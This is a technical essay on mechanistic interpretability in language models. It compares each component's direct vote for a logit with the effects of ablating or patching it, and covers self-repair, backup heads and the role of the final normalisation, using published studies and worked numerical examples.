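To identify the rule the Name Mover Heads follow, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that name, and read off the logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign reversed, the same test gave 98% for the two opposing heads and 12% for an average head. The opposing heads therefore lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging reduces the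 model's loss when it is wrong.

The margin is harder to account for. Wang and colleagues built a circuit, a subset of components that is supposed to produce the behaviour, from 26 heads. They replaced all other heads with their averages and left the MLP layers in place. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's mean logit difference of 3.56. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. For some sets of heads, found by a deliberate search, the logit differences of the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09. The circuit includes the backup heads that take over when the usual ones are missing, but these results suggest that it still leaves out parts that the full model uses. Keeping 87% of the logit difference therefore doesn't mean that the circuit contains 87% of the mechanism.

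Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors. They had described it as finding the names, dropping any that appear twice, and giving the one that remains. This should fail when both names appear twice, so they added a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. Errors increased as predicted, but the model still got most of the prompts with both names repeated right, even though dropping every repeated name would leave no name to give.

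Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed this up with prompts that mention Mary two or three times. GPT-2 small's logit difference fell to 2.12 and 1.23, while the circuit on its own scored 2.72 and 3.17. They traced the circuit's higher scores to the ablation used to test it, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. This removed the signal that Mary was also a repeated name, so the circuit always steered away from John. In the full model, one of the heads responsible for this steering divides its attention between the two repeated names.

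The most direct test of errors is in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which separated the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from the under 1% that it gets wrong. With the other heads replaced by averages, the 26-head circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit answered most of the prompts in the second group correctly.

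Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads that the circuit had omitted, and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced on fresh prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. They scored only two candidate names, so a circuit with a simple bias towards the repeated name would also reproduce some errors, but the enlarged circuit did better than a control with such a bias.

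In one case they traced, the model answered "Vanessa" when it should have answered "Katie". The restored heads changed what the Name Mover Heads read, so a positive head retrieved "Katie" less and a negative head retrieved it more. Both changes favour "Vanessa". The Name Mover Heads and their copying rule were apparently unchanged, and the error came from their inputs. This suggests that the copying rule explains well how the votes reach the logits, but that rule alone isn't enough to predict when the model will be wrong.

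### Facts in Pythia

Analysis of name prompts focuses mainly on two tokens. Factual questions have many plausible answers, so Chughtai and colleagues looked at how each component's votes spread over them. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, on 106 prompts about 10 relations, for example "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each prompt, they made one list of other facts about the subject, such as "Rome", and another of other answers to the same type of question, such as "Spain".

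They also split each head's vote for the correct answer by source position. They called a head a subject head if, on average over prompts with the same relation, at least ten times as much of its vote came from the subject words as from the relation words. They called it a relation head if at least ten times as much came from the relation words, and a mixed head otherwise.

| Component | Where its votes come from | What it raises |
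|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain" |
| Mixed heads | Both | Many countries, with "Italy" ahead of the others |
| MLP layers | Not split by position | Many countries, with no preference for "Italy" |

The model answers "Italy" because it is on both lists. Subject heads raise the logits of facts about the subject whatever the question is, so one of them raises "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads for capital cities raise much the same cities for every country. Patching the strongest relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that these heads don't depend on the subject.

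The rules also explain some unexpected runners-up. After the Colosseum prompt, the model ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. If the model looked up only the country, we would not expect "Rome" to rank so high, but votes from subject heads would put it there. This is decent evidence for the additive account.

However, Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much of the margin each kind of component supplies. They note that the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary, and that relation heads seem to depend more on the subject in larger models. They also kept only prompts where the model ranked the correct answer among its top ten tokens, usually first, so there are few errors on which to test the account.

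Zhang and colleagues later tested automatically extracted circuits, not votes, on multiple-choice science questions. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a circuit with 1% of the connections gave the model's answer on 80.3% of the questions that the model got right and 54.4% of those it got wrong. Wrong answers tend to have small margins, so part of this gap may only mean that close decisions are easy to disturb. In a Llama model, a circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but on only 46.7% of correct answers with margins as small as those of the errors. The evidence that circuits miss the causes of errors is therefore weaker here than for the name prompts.

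### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues applied this kind of explanation to single neurons. They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B has one token for each number up to 1,000, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one step.

They first used activation patching to find the important components, then narrowed these down to 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, separately for each of the four arithmetic operations. Keeping these neurons and replacing the less important ones with averages was enough to preserve most of the model's performance. (Before this narrowing, the circuit had scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is the full model.)

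To identify a neuron's rule, Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activation for every pair of operands and projected its output vector onto the number tokens. They multiplied the two to get the neuron's effect on the correct answer for each prompt. They then compared the prompts where this effect was strongest with the prompts that a candidate rule covers, and accepted the rule if the overlap exceeded 0.6. This classified 91% of the neurons. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the numbers in this range. If another neuron raised numbers that end in 8, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could narrow the choice. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics. Some of the neurons respond to only one operand and write information for later layers, so their own votes are not useful.

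Two ablation experiments support the rules. Setting all the neurons of one type to zero reduced accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other prompts. In the other, Nikankin and colleagues used each prompt's operands and correct result to work out which rules should apply, then ablated the neurons that follow those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The rules therefore predict which neurons matter for a given prompt.

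They are much less useful for predicting which sums the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. On average, more neurons applied to the failed prompts than to the successful ones, contrary to their suspicion that too few rules apply to the failed prompts. The total vote for the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed prompts, but they found this by adding up votes after the fact. This total also leaves out the votes for the wrong number that won, which are needed to explain an error.

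*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) posed a more basic challenge a few months later. It reports that three models, including GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, add with a version of the clock algorithm. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve that moves forward as it circles, so the point can reflect both the number's size and its remainder after division. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two operands to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 use this helix to set the logits.

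These findings may be compatible. A neuron that reads one part of the helix would respond to results in a certain range or with a certain remainder, so it could look like a separate heuristic. If the model has the sum before the neurons vote, the bag of heuristics describes how the model turns that sum into a token, and the addition happens earlier. For addition in GPT-J, the helix account seems more complete because it covers the steps before the votes. But it does not explain how the models subtract, multiply and divide, which the bag of heuristics also covers.

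Nikankin and colleagues also note that they defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the neurons. They add that the results may not carry over to models that split numbers into single digits, because such models could work through a sum digit by digit.

### Excluded digits in Sudoku

Sudoku suits this form of explanation because its rules exclude moves. A digit can't go in a cell if it already appears in the same row, column or 3×3 box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on the steps of a program that solves Sudoku puzzles. The model has 729 tokens for moves, one for each digit in each cell, and solves 97.5% of unseen puzzles.

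Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one column, row or box of the grid. Kniazev and Fijalkow counted these heads' votes on 6,400 puzzles. A head lowered the logits for placing a digit anywhere in its region if the digit already appeared there, and raised them otherwise.

They then checked three heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output at the end of the clues with its average over 1,280 other puzzles. If a head excludes digits, ablating it should raise the logits of illegal moves in its region. As a control, they measured the logits of illegal moves in another region of the same type, one the head does not cover.

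| Head | Region | Change in illegal moves, own region | Change in illegal moves, control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.937 | −0.108 |

The effect appears only where the rule says it should, which is stronger evidence than the votes alone.

The last MLP layer follows a different rule. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. Each neuron raises the logits of all nine moves for its cell by about the same amount, 3.00 on average. Its vote would therefore be almost zero in a comparison of two digits in that cell, but one of the largest in a comparison with a move in another cell. The choice of digit mostly happens before this layer, by which point the correct digit already ranked first within its cell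 in 98.77% of about 1.07 million cases.

When Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill, the correct move lost 11.4 logits and 0.59 of its probability. This is far more than the 3.00 from the vote count, but the two figures may measure different things, because the 3.00 comes from the neurons' output weights and a neuron's actual vote also depends on its activation. They had selected neurons whose activation was on average at least 3 higher when one digit remained than in any other situation. If 3.00 is the vote per unit of activation, the actual votes would be 9 or more, close to the ablation result.

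All of this concerns one model and one type of puzzle. Kniazev and Fijalkow also don't use the rules to predict which 2.5% of puzzles the model will fail. They could look for puzzles where a head fails to exclude a digit in its region and check whether the model then makes the corresponding illegal move.

### What a good count leaves open

Even when the rules are right, a count doesn't show why each component voted as it did. A Name Mover Head's vote reflects the name it attended to, but other heads determine where it attends. Kniazev and Fijalkow likewise describe what their heads write after attending to a region, but say they have no full account of how the heads select it. In the arithmetic case, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs information about both operands, and its vote doesn't show where the model combined them.

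The count also doesn't show whether the votes are independent. Suppose ten neurons each favour the right answer over its rival by 0.5, and all the other components together favour the rival by 3, so the right answer leads by 2. If the neurons work separately and one fails to respond, the right answer still leads by 1.5. If all ten depend on the same earlier estimate of the answer, the count is the same, but a single error in that estimate could remove all their votes and leave the rival ahead by 3.

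Chughtai and colleagues address part of this by patching relation heads, since those heads seem not to use the subject. The case of mixed heads is less clear, because information about the subject has often already moved to the relation words by the time a mixed head reads them. The head's votes from the subject and from the relation words can then have the same source.

The Sudoku heads in the table overlap too. Box 5 lies within columns 4 to 6, so a digit in this box can lead both heads to vote against the same moves. The head for box 5 is also two layers later and may use what the earlier head wrote. Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated the heads one at a time, which doesn't separate these possibilities. Ablating both together and comparing the result with the sum of the two separate effects would show how far the second vote depends on the first.

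## Does removing the largest contributor change the answer most?

Measurements in several models show that a component's direct contribution to a logit doesn't reliably predict the effect of deleting it. Deleting a head that contributes 4 to the logit of "Paris" may not lower that logit by about 4, and the component with the largest contribution may not be the one whose removal does the most harm.

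### Direct, indirect and total effects

An ablation changes a logit by two routes. The component's own vote disappears, and the later components, which read the residual stream, now compute something different. McGrath and colleagues separate these routes with definitions from causal inference. Let $a$ be the component's output in the ordinary run and $\tilde a$ its replacement. Let $m$ stand for the outputs of all later components in the ordinary run, and $\tilde m$ for the outputs they give once $\tilde a$ is in place. If $L(a, m)$ is the logit of the chosen token, then

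$$\text{total effect} = L(\tilde a, \tilde m) - L(a, m)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = L(\tilde a, m) - L(a, m)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = L(a, \tilde m) - L(a, m)$$

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, we change the component's output and keep the later components' outputs as they were. To measure the indirect effect, we keep the component's original output but have the later components behave as if it had changed.

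For the direct and indirect effects, we hold $S$ at its recorded value, as in a vote count, so the direct effect is a difference between two votes:

$$\text{direct effect} = \text{vote}_t(\tilde a) - \text{vote}_t(a)$$

If the replacement is a vector of zeros, its vote is zero, so the direct effect is $-\text{vote}_t(a)$, the DLA value with its sign reversed, as long as $S$ stays fixed. (McGrath and colleagues write the direct effect and the DLA value as equal, but their definition gives them opposite signs.) If the replacement comes from another prompt, its vote also contributes to the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues argue that this vote is usually negligible when the other prompts are well chosen, since a replacement that still strongly favoured the answer would be a poor ablation.

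The "Paris" example from earlier shows how the effects can differ. Head A adds $(4, 0)$ to the stream and the MLP layer adds $(2, -1)$. Suppose the MLP layer comes after head A, and that it writes $(6, -1)$ when head A's output is zero. With $S$ held at 5, the logits of "Paris" are:

| Measurement | Head A's output | MLP layer's output | Logit of "Paris" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | (4, 0) | (2, −1) | 7 | |
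| Direct effect | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 3 | −4 |
| Indirect effect | (4, 0) | (6, −1) | 11 | +4 |
| Total effect | (0, 0) | (6, −1) | 7 | 0 |

Head A has the largest vote, but ablating it doesn't change the answer at all. When $S$ is fixed, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. Here $S$ is still 5 after the ablation, because the final stream is again $(7, 1)$. Ablations usually change $S$ too, which adds another term to the sum.

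McGrath and colleagues' data contradicted their expectation that the indirect effect of removing a head would add to the damage. Most people would have expected the same. Later components were trained on streams that contain head A's output, so removing it may also break whatever depended on it, and the total damage should be at least as large as the lost vote.

### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

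McGrath and colleagues compared votes with ablations in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts whose completion is a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each attention and MLP layer, they calculated the centred vote for the model's most likely next token. They then replaced the layer's output at the last position with its output on another prompt, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the same token's logit.

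They did this with 15 replacement prompts for each case and averaged the effects. Researchers call this resample ablation. Its advantage over inserting zeros is that the layer does produce the inserted vector on some input. But the method is noisy. Single replacements gave quite different results, and only the average reliably brought the layer's own vote down to about zero.

For most prompts and layers, the vote was larger than the effect of the ablation. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no votes. Many middle layers had sizeable votes, but removing them did little damage.

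To find out why the ablation did less damage than expected, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every later layer's vote during the ablated run. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20's vote for the answer much larger. The other attention layers' votes hardly changed. Several late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues called the increase in the later attention layer the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The more general name is self-repair.

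Next they added up the changes in all the later layers' votes and compared this sum with the vote that the ablation removed, fitting a line across the prompts for each attention layer. A slope of one would mean full restoration. Past layer 13 the slope was below one, and around the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the later layers restored roughly 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer with a vote of 2 lowers the answer's logit by only about 0.6. The line fit best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. The relationship weakened in the last few layers, because little of the model remained to respond.

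The 70% figure applies to whole layers, in one model, on one type of prompt. Removing a whole attention layer is a large change, and it might provoke a response that removing a single head would not.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested this by ablating one head at a time. Their main model was Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens of the Pile, the collection of text that its developers had trained it on. At each token they recorded the head's vote for the word that actually came next. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in that word's logit. They define

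$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own vote. Unrelated text rarely makes a head favour the right word, so this change is close to minus the original vote. In their example, a head has a vote of 0.5 and its removal costs only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Self-repair can also be negative. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by 0.8, the self-repair is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda describe this as breakage further down the model. The original expectation would have predicted this result everywhere.

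Many heads in Pythia-1B were partly repaired on average. The pattern held in other models, including other sizes of Pythia, two GPT-2 models and Llama 7B. Some of the repaired heads were in Pythia's last layer, where attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation can respond to a head's removal. The next section covers this effect.

The averages hide wide variation between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in the smaller Pythia-410M. Two of the heads were clearly repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's whole vote. When repair exceeds the vote, deleting a head that votes for the right word makes that word more likely. For the other two heads, the vote and the effect of the ablation had no clear relationship. One of these had substantial votes, so noise around a weak signal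 doesn't explain it.

Rushing and Nanda conclude that a general rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is wrong, and that self-repair is unlikely to have a single simple mechanism. They also caution that a few tokens where a head's vote is tiny can dominate an average repair percentage. A head with a vote of 0.01 whose removal raises the logit by 0.2, for example, would count as repaired 21 times over. Their summary figures therefore use only the 2% of tokens where a head's vote is largest. This is sensible because most heads matter on few tokens, but it means the figures describe each head at its most active.

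How much this matters depends on what the ranking is for. Rushing and Nanda point out that someone looking for a circuit only has to decide whether a component belongs in it. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so halving their measured effects would leave most of the list intact. Borderline components could still be misjudged, as could components in narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

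*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in people and language models, checks DLA against the ablation of individual heads on its own prompts and reports strong agreement. This is compatible with the other results, given how much repair varies between heads and prompts. In a new setting, then, one can't assume either a large gap between DLA and ablation or none.

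### Backup heads

Repair is nearly complete on the prompts about Mary and John, which test a narrow task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, other heads that normally contributed little began to copy the right name. Wang and colleagues called these Backup Name Mover Heads.

On the prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the logit difference between the two names was 2.57. Removing all three main Name Mover Heads changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads made up for the rest. By votes, these three heads are the main reason that the model answers "Mary", but an analyst who ranked heads by ablation alone might leave them out of the explanation.

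Vote counts can also err in the opposite direction, by missing backup heads. A backup that is inactive in the ordinary run has a vote near zero, as does a head that has nothing to do with names. Gong and colleagues prove that other methods share this weakness. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score based on these measurements can separate them. The two differ only once the main heads are removed, so Gong and colleagues search for backups by ablating each candidate a second time with the main heads missing.

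It is strange that a model has backups, since nobody deletes its heads in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a cause. This is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They conjecture that ordinary training sometimes damages a component by accident, which would also reward robustness, but they have no direct evidence for this.

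Rushing and Nanda favour a different account, the iterative inference hypothesis. In this view, the stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer refines. Several heads can copy a name. The earliest one to detect that a name needs copying does so, and also writes a signal to the stream that the copying is done. If an ablation removes that head, the stream still indicates that the name needs copying, and a later head copies it instead. "Backup" would then be a misleading name for a later head that does the same job.

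Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence fits the hypothesis well. The backup heads copy names in ordinary text even when nothing is ablated. They also copied names when given the stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read. In GPT-2 Medium, one head's votes fell when Rushing and Nanda added its output to its input, as expected if the output signals that a task is complete. But they also list evidence against the hypothesis. Heads that perform very basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired, and some circuits need a fixed sequence of different heads.

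### Does repair shrink in larger models?

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that larger models did less self-repair on name prompts. One might expect the opposite if self-repair were a general property of transformers, since larger models have more heads to spare. They studied six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in each model, then compared the votes lost with the fall in the logit difference.

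In their method, the fall at the output exactly equals the lost votes minus the total repair. The repair consists of changes in other components' votes and a term for the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that had voted against the right name and now did so less, 0.51 came from all the other heads and MLP layers, and the remaining 0.14 or so came from the normalisation.

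Gupta and colleagues then compared the Pythia models on ablations that removed 0.5 logits of votes. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, so its answer was slightly stronger than before the ablation. The 12-billion-parameter model restored about 0.12, so its answer was about 0.38 logits weaker.

They also tested whether the responding heads cause the repair. At a somewhat larger loss, they held the main responding heads at their outputs from the ordinary run and measured the damage again.

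| Pythia model | Votes lost | Fall in logit difference | Fall with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative fall means that the answer got stronger. In the three smallest models, deleting the heads with the largest votes for the right name did no damage on average. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads fixed to prevent them from repairing the answer, the damage in the two smallest models came close to the lost votes, roughly as the vote count predicts. In the three largest models the damage exceeded the lost votes, and in the 2.8-billion-parameter model it was twice as large. Those three models met the old expectation that ablation should do at least as much harm as the lost vote,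 but only with the repair prevented.

The 1.4-billion-parameter model doesn't fit the trend with size, and I see no obvious reason in the table. Gupta and colleagues also held only some heads fixed, chosen to cover 90% of the positive response from attention heads, so other components could still adjust. Every number comes from name prompts. The trend is interesting, but I would not rely on it for facts or arithmetic until someone repeats the experiment on those tasks.

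### Votes and patching in reward models

In the cases so far, ablation did less harm than the votes predicted. Nadaf found mostly the opposite in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 64 attention and MLP layers. Nadaf took a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, calculated each layer's contribution to the score, and then replaced each layer's activations, one layer at a time, with those from the other answer. Nadaf compared the contributions with the effects of patching using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the layers in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

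| Type of answer pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP layer, MLP 31, had the largest contribution at 5.60, followed by the two MLP layers before it, but patching these late layers had almost no effect. The largest patching effect, 30.31, came from the first MLP layer, MLP 0, whose contribution was unremarkable. Ranking layers by contribution would have given a misleading prediction of which patch changes the score most.

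Each correlation comes from only one pair of answers, the first in its category, so the six values are weaker evidence than the number of layers suggests of how votes and patching compare over a whole dataset. Nadaf acknowledges this and describes the individual values as point estimates.

The contributions also cover only the final token, whereas a patch replaces a layer's activations at every position. The first MLP layer mostly processes individual words, so swapping its output throughout an answer is a little like overwriting the words of one answer with those of the other. The score can then change for reasons unrelated to preference. Across 200 helpfulness pairs, the two answers' Skywork scores differed by 6.4 on average. An effect of 30.31 is almost five times that, which suggests the patched model was processing a garbled mixture rather than a slightly worse answer.

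Nadaf explains the weak effect of the late layers by redundancy: parallel paths compensate for a missing late MLP layer. This can't be the reason for MLP 31, because no layer comes after it to compensate. A simpler possibility is that MLP 31 contributes about equally to both answers' scores. The direct effect of a patch is the difference between two votes, so if 5.60 is the layer's contribution to one score and its contribution to the other is similar, swapping them would barely affect which answer wins.

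### Is the vote wrong, or the ablation?

One reading of the gap is that votes overstate importance. If the model gives the same answer without a head, it is hard to argue that the answer depended on that head. McGrath and colleagues lean this way when they warn against unembedding a single layer's output, because doing so treats its direct effect as the only one that matters. The argument is strongest when a later component cancels part of a head's vote in the ordinary run, since the vote then overstates the head's effect even when nothing is ablated.

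The opposing view is that ablation measures the behaviour of a damaged model. Rushing and Nanda note that ablation can produce combinations of activations that no input would cause and that training did not prepare the model to handle. They initially assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but later found that part of the effect was a mathematical consequence of the final normalisation. They suspect that other parts will have similarly mundane explanations.

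The result also depends on the replacement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this precise for models that judge whether a statement is true or false. They pair each statement with one of the opposite truth value and put every possible replacement $v$ for a neuron's activation on a single scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. A value of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it has on the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$, so setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which pushes its activation further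 towards "false" than the false statement does. A researcher who thinks of zero as "off" would therefore run a much stronger intervention than intended, though with a different pair of activations it might be weaker.

Ahmad and colleagues then varied $\lambda$ gradually. Between −1 and +1, the contributions of most later neurons and other small units changed roughly linearly with $\lambda$. Of the 81 units they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the neuron mainly responsible for the verdict. They found no threshold at which a dormant unit switched on. They conclude that self-repair is mostly a weakening of opposition already present in the ordinary run.

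If they are right, the damaged-model reading is only half correct. The size of an ablation effect depends partly on the replacement used, but the response behind it also occurs in the intact model. However, this conclusion rests on one true-or-false task and on units selected because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth. They also tested the name circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the same straight-line pattern, but the Backup Name Mover Heads remain the best example of components that do little until others are removed.

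Ablations can also be implemented incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two implementations of the same head ablation on a copying task. One came from existing code and intervened at the wrong point in the layer. The two implementations' scores for the heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A disagreement between votes and ablation is therefore not necessarily evidence against the votes.

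A correct ablation and a correct vote count can disagree because they concern different situations. A hospital's meter readings show that its power came from the grid today, but only a power cut, or a test of one, shows whether its generator can keep the lights on. Similarly, votes show which components' outputs made up a logit on a particular run, which helps explain why GPT-2 small favoured "Mary" on this prompt. The total effect, measured by ablation, shows what the logit would have been if the output in one place had been different, which matters to someone who plans to prune a head or suppress a behaviour.

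McGrath and colleagues point out that if one attention layer supplies the answer and another would have supplied it anyway, it isn't clear whether the first layer is responsible. They suggest that philosophical work on actual causation, which deals with backup causes of this sort, may help. In practice, it is often enough to report both the component's direct contribution and the effect of removing it, say what replaced the component, and treat a large gap between the two numbers as a sign that later components or the normalisation responded.

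## What does the final normalisation do to the votes?

A vote count fixes the final normalisation's scale factor $S$ at its value from the model's ordinary run. Analysts make mistakes when they skip the normalisation, apply it to each component separately, or expect $S$ to stay the same after an ablation. A few components have almost no votes and matter mainly because they change $S$, so even a correct count misses them.

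### Leaving the normalisation out

The quickest way to count votes is to take the dot product of each component's output with the unembedding vector, without dividing by $S$. In the "Paris" example, where $S$ is 5, this makes every vote five times too large. Each component keeps its rank and its share of the total, so the division isn't needed to rank components at one position of one prompt.

It does distort averages over several prompts, because each prompt has its own $S$. Suppose two heads, C and D, have these dot products with the unembedding vector of the right answer on two prompts:

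| | Prompt with $S = 5$ | Prompt with $S = 20$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head C, dot product | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Head D, dot product | 5 | 40 | 22.5 |
| Head C, vote | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Head D, vote | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Without $S$, head D seems to contribute more. Its lead comes entirely from the second prompt, where the model divides everything by 20.

Omitting $S$ also does little harm in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, which looks for heads that favour a user's instruction over a conflicting one in the system prompt. Each head's two contributions go to the same logit at the same position, so they share the same $S$, and omitting it can't change which is larger. But the method selects a head only if the gap between the two exceeds a fixed margin, and without $S$ this margin is easier to exceed on prompts where $S$ is large.

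The paper's formula also has no gain, and leaving out the gain is riskier. The gain multiplies each entry of the stream by a different number, so it can change the order of the components. Suppose the gain in the "Paris" example were $(0.5, 2)$ instead of one. $S$ would still be 5, because the model applies the gain after the division. The votes for "Paris" over "Rome" would be:

| Component | Gain left out | Gain included |
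|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 | 2.5 |
| Head A | 4 | 2 |
| Head B | −3 | −6 |
| MLP layer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 1.5 |

Head A goes from making the largest contribution to "Paris" to making the smallest. Folding the gain into the unembedding beforehand avoids this mistake.

### Normalising each component separately

It is also tempting to run each component's output through the model's final normalisation as if it were a complete stream. Each output is then divided by its own scale:

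| Component | Output | Its own scale | Result for "Paris" | Correct vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Head A | (4, 0) | 2.83 | 7.07 | 4 |
| Head B | (0, 3) | 2.12 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP layer | (2, −1) | 1.58 | 6.32 | 2 |
| Total | (7, 1) | | 18.39 | 7 |

Dividing a vector by its own scale also discards its length, which is a bigger problem than the wrong total. The result measures only how well the vector's direction matches the unembedding vector. Suppose a further neuron adds $(0.1, 0)$ to the stream. Its vote for "Paris" is about 0.1, but dividing by its own scale gives it 7.07, the same as head A, which writes 40 times as much in the same direction. Tiny components can therefore rank at the top.

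LayerNorm causes another error because it adds a bias at the end. An analyst who applies the whole function to each of GPT-2 small's 157 components counts that bias 157 times.

Bhargav and Gu (2024) describe this procedure in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*. They trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences of vectors in which each vector is a constant times the previous one, plus a fixed vector. The model outputs a vector of 40 numbers instead of token logits, so they scored each head by the dot product of its projected output with the correct next vector. According to their text, they applied the final layer normalisation to each head's output before the unembedding. Scores were positive for heads in the first layer, near zero in the second and negative in the third. Bhargav and Gu hypothesise that the first layer overshoots the answer and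 the third layer corrects it.

This procedure should leave the signs unchanged, since it divides by a positive number. But the scores don't include the length of each head's output, so they can't show whether the first layer overshoots. The evidence for a correction in the third layer is better, because the weights of those heads resemble a negative identity matrix, so the heads subtract roughly what they attend to.

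### Removing a component changes S

A correctly scaled vote still doesn't predict what happens when someone removes the component, even if all the other components keep their outputs. Without head A, the final stream in the example is $(3, 1)$ and its scale is $S' = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The logit of "Paris" becomes $15 / 2.24 = 6.71$, whereas subtracting head A's vote of 4 from the original logit of 7 would give 3. The logit is higher than 3 because the model divides what remains of the stream by a smaller number, not because a later layer compensates.

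Rushing and Nanda derive a formula for this effect. Let $x$ be the final stream, $\Delta$ the change in it after the ablation, and $u$ the unembedding vector with the centring and gain folded in. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{u \cdot (x + \Delta)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'} \left( \frac{u \cdot x}{S} + \frac{u \cdot \Delta}{S} \right)$$

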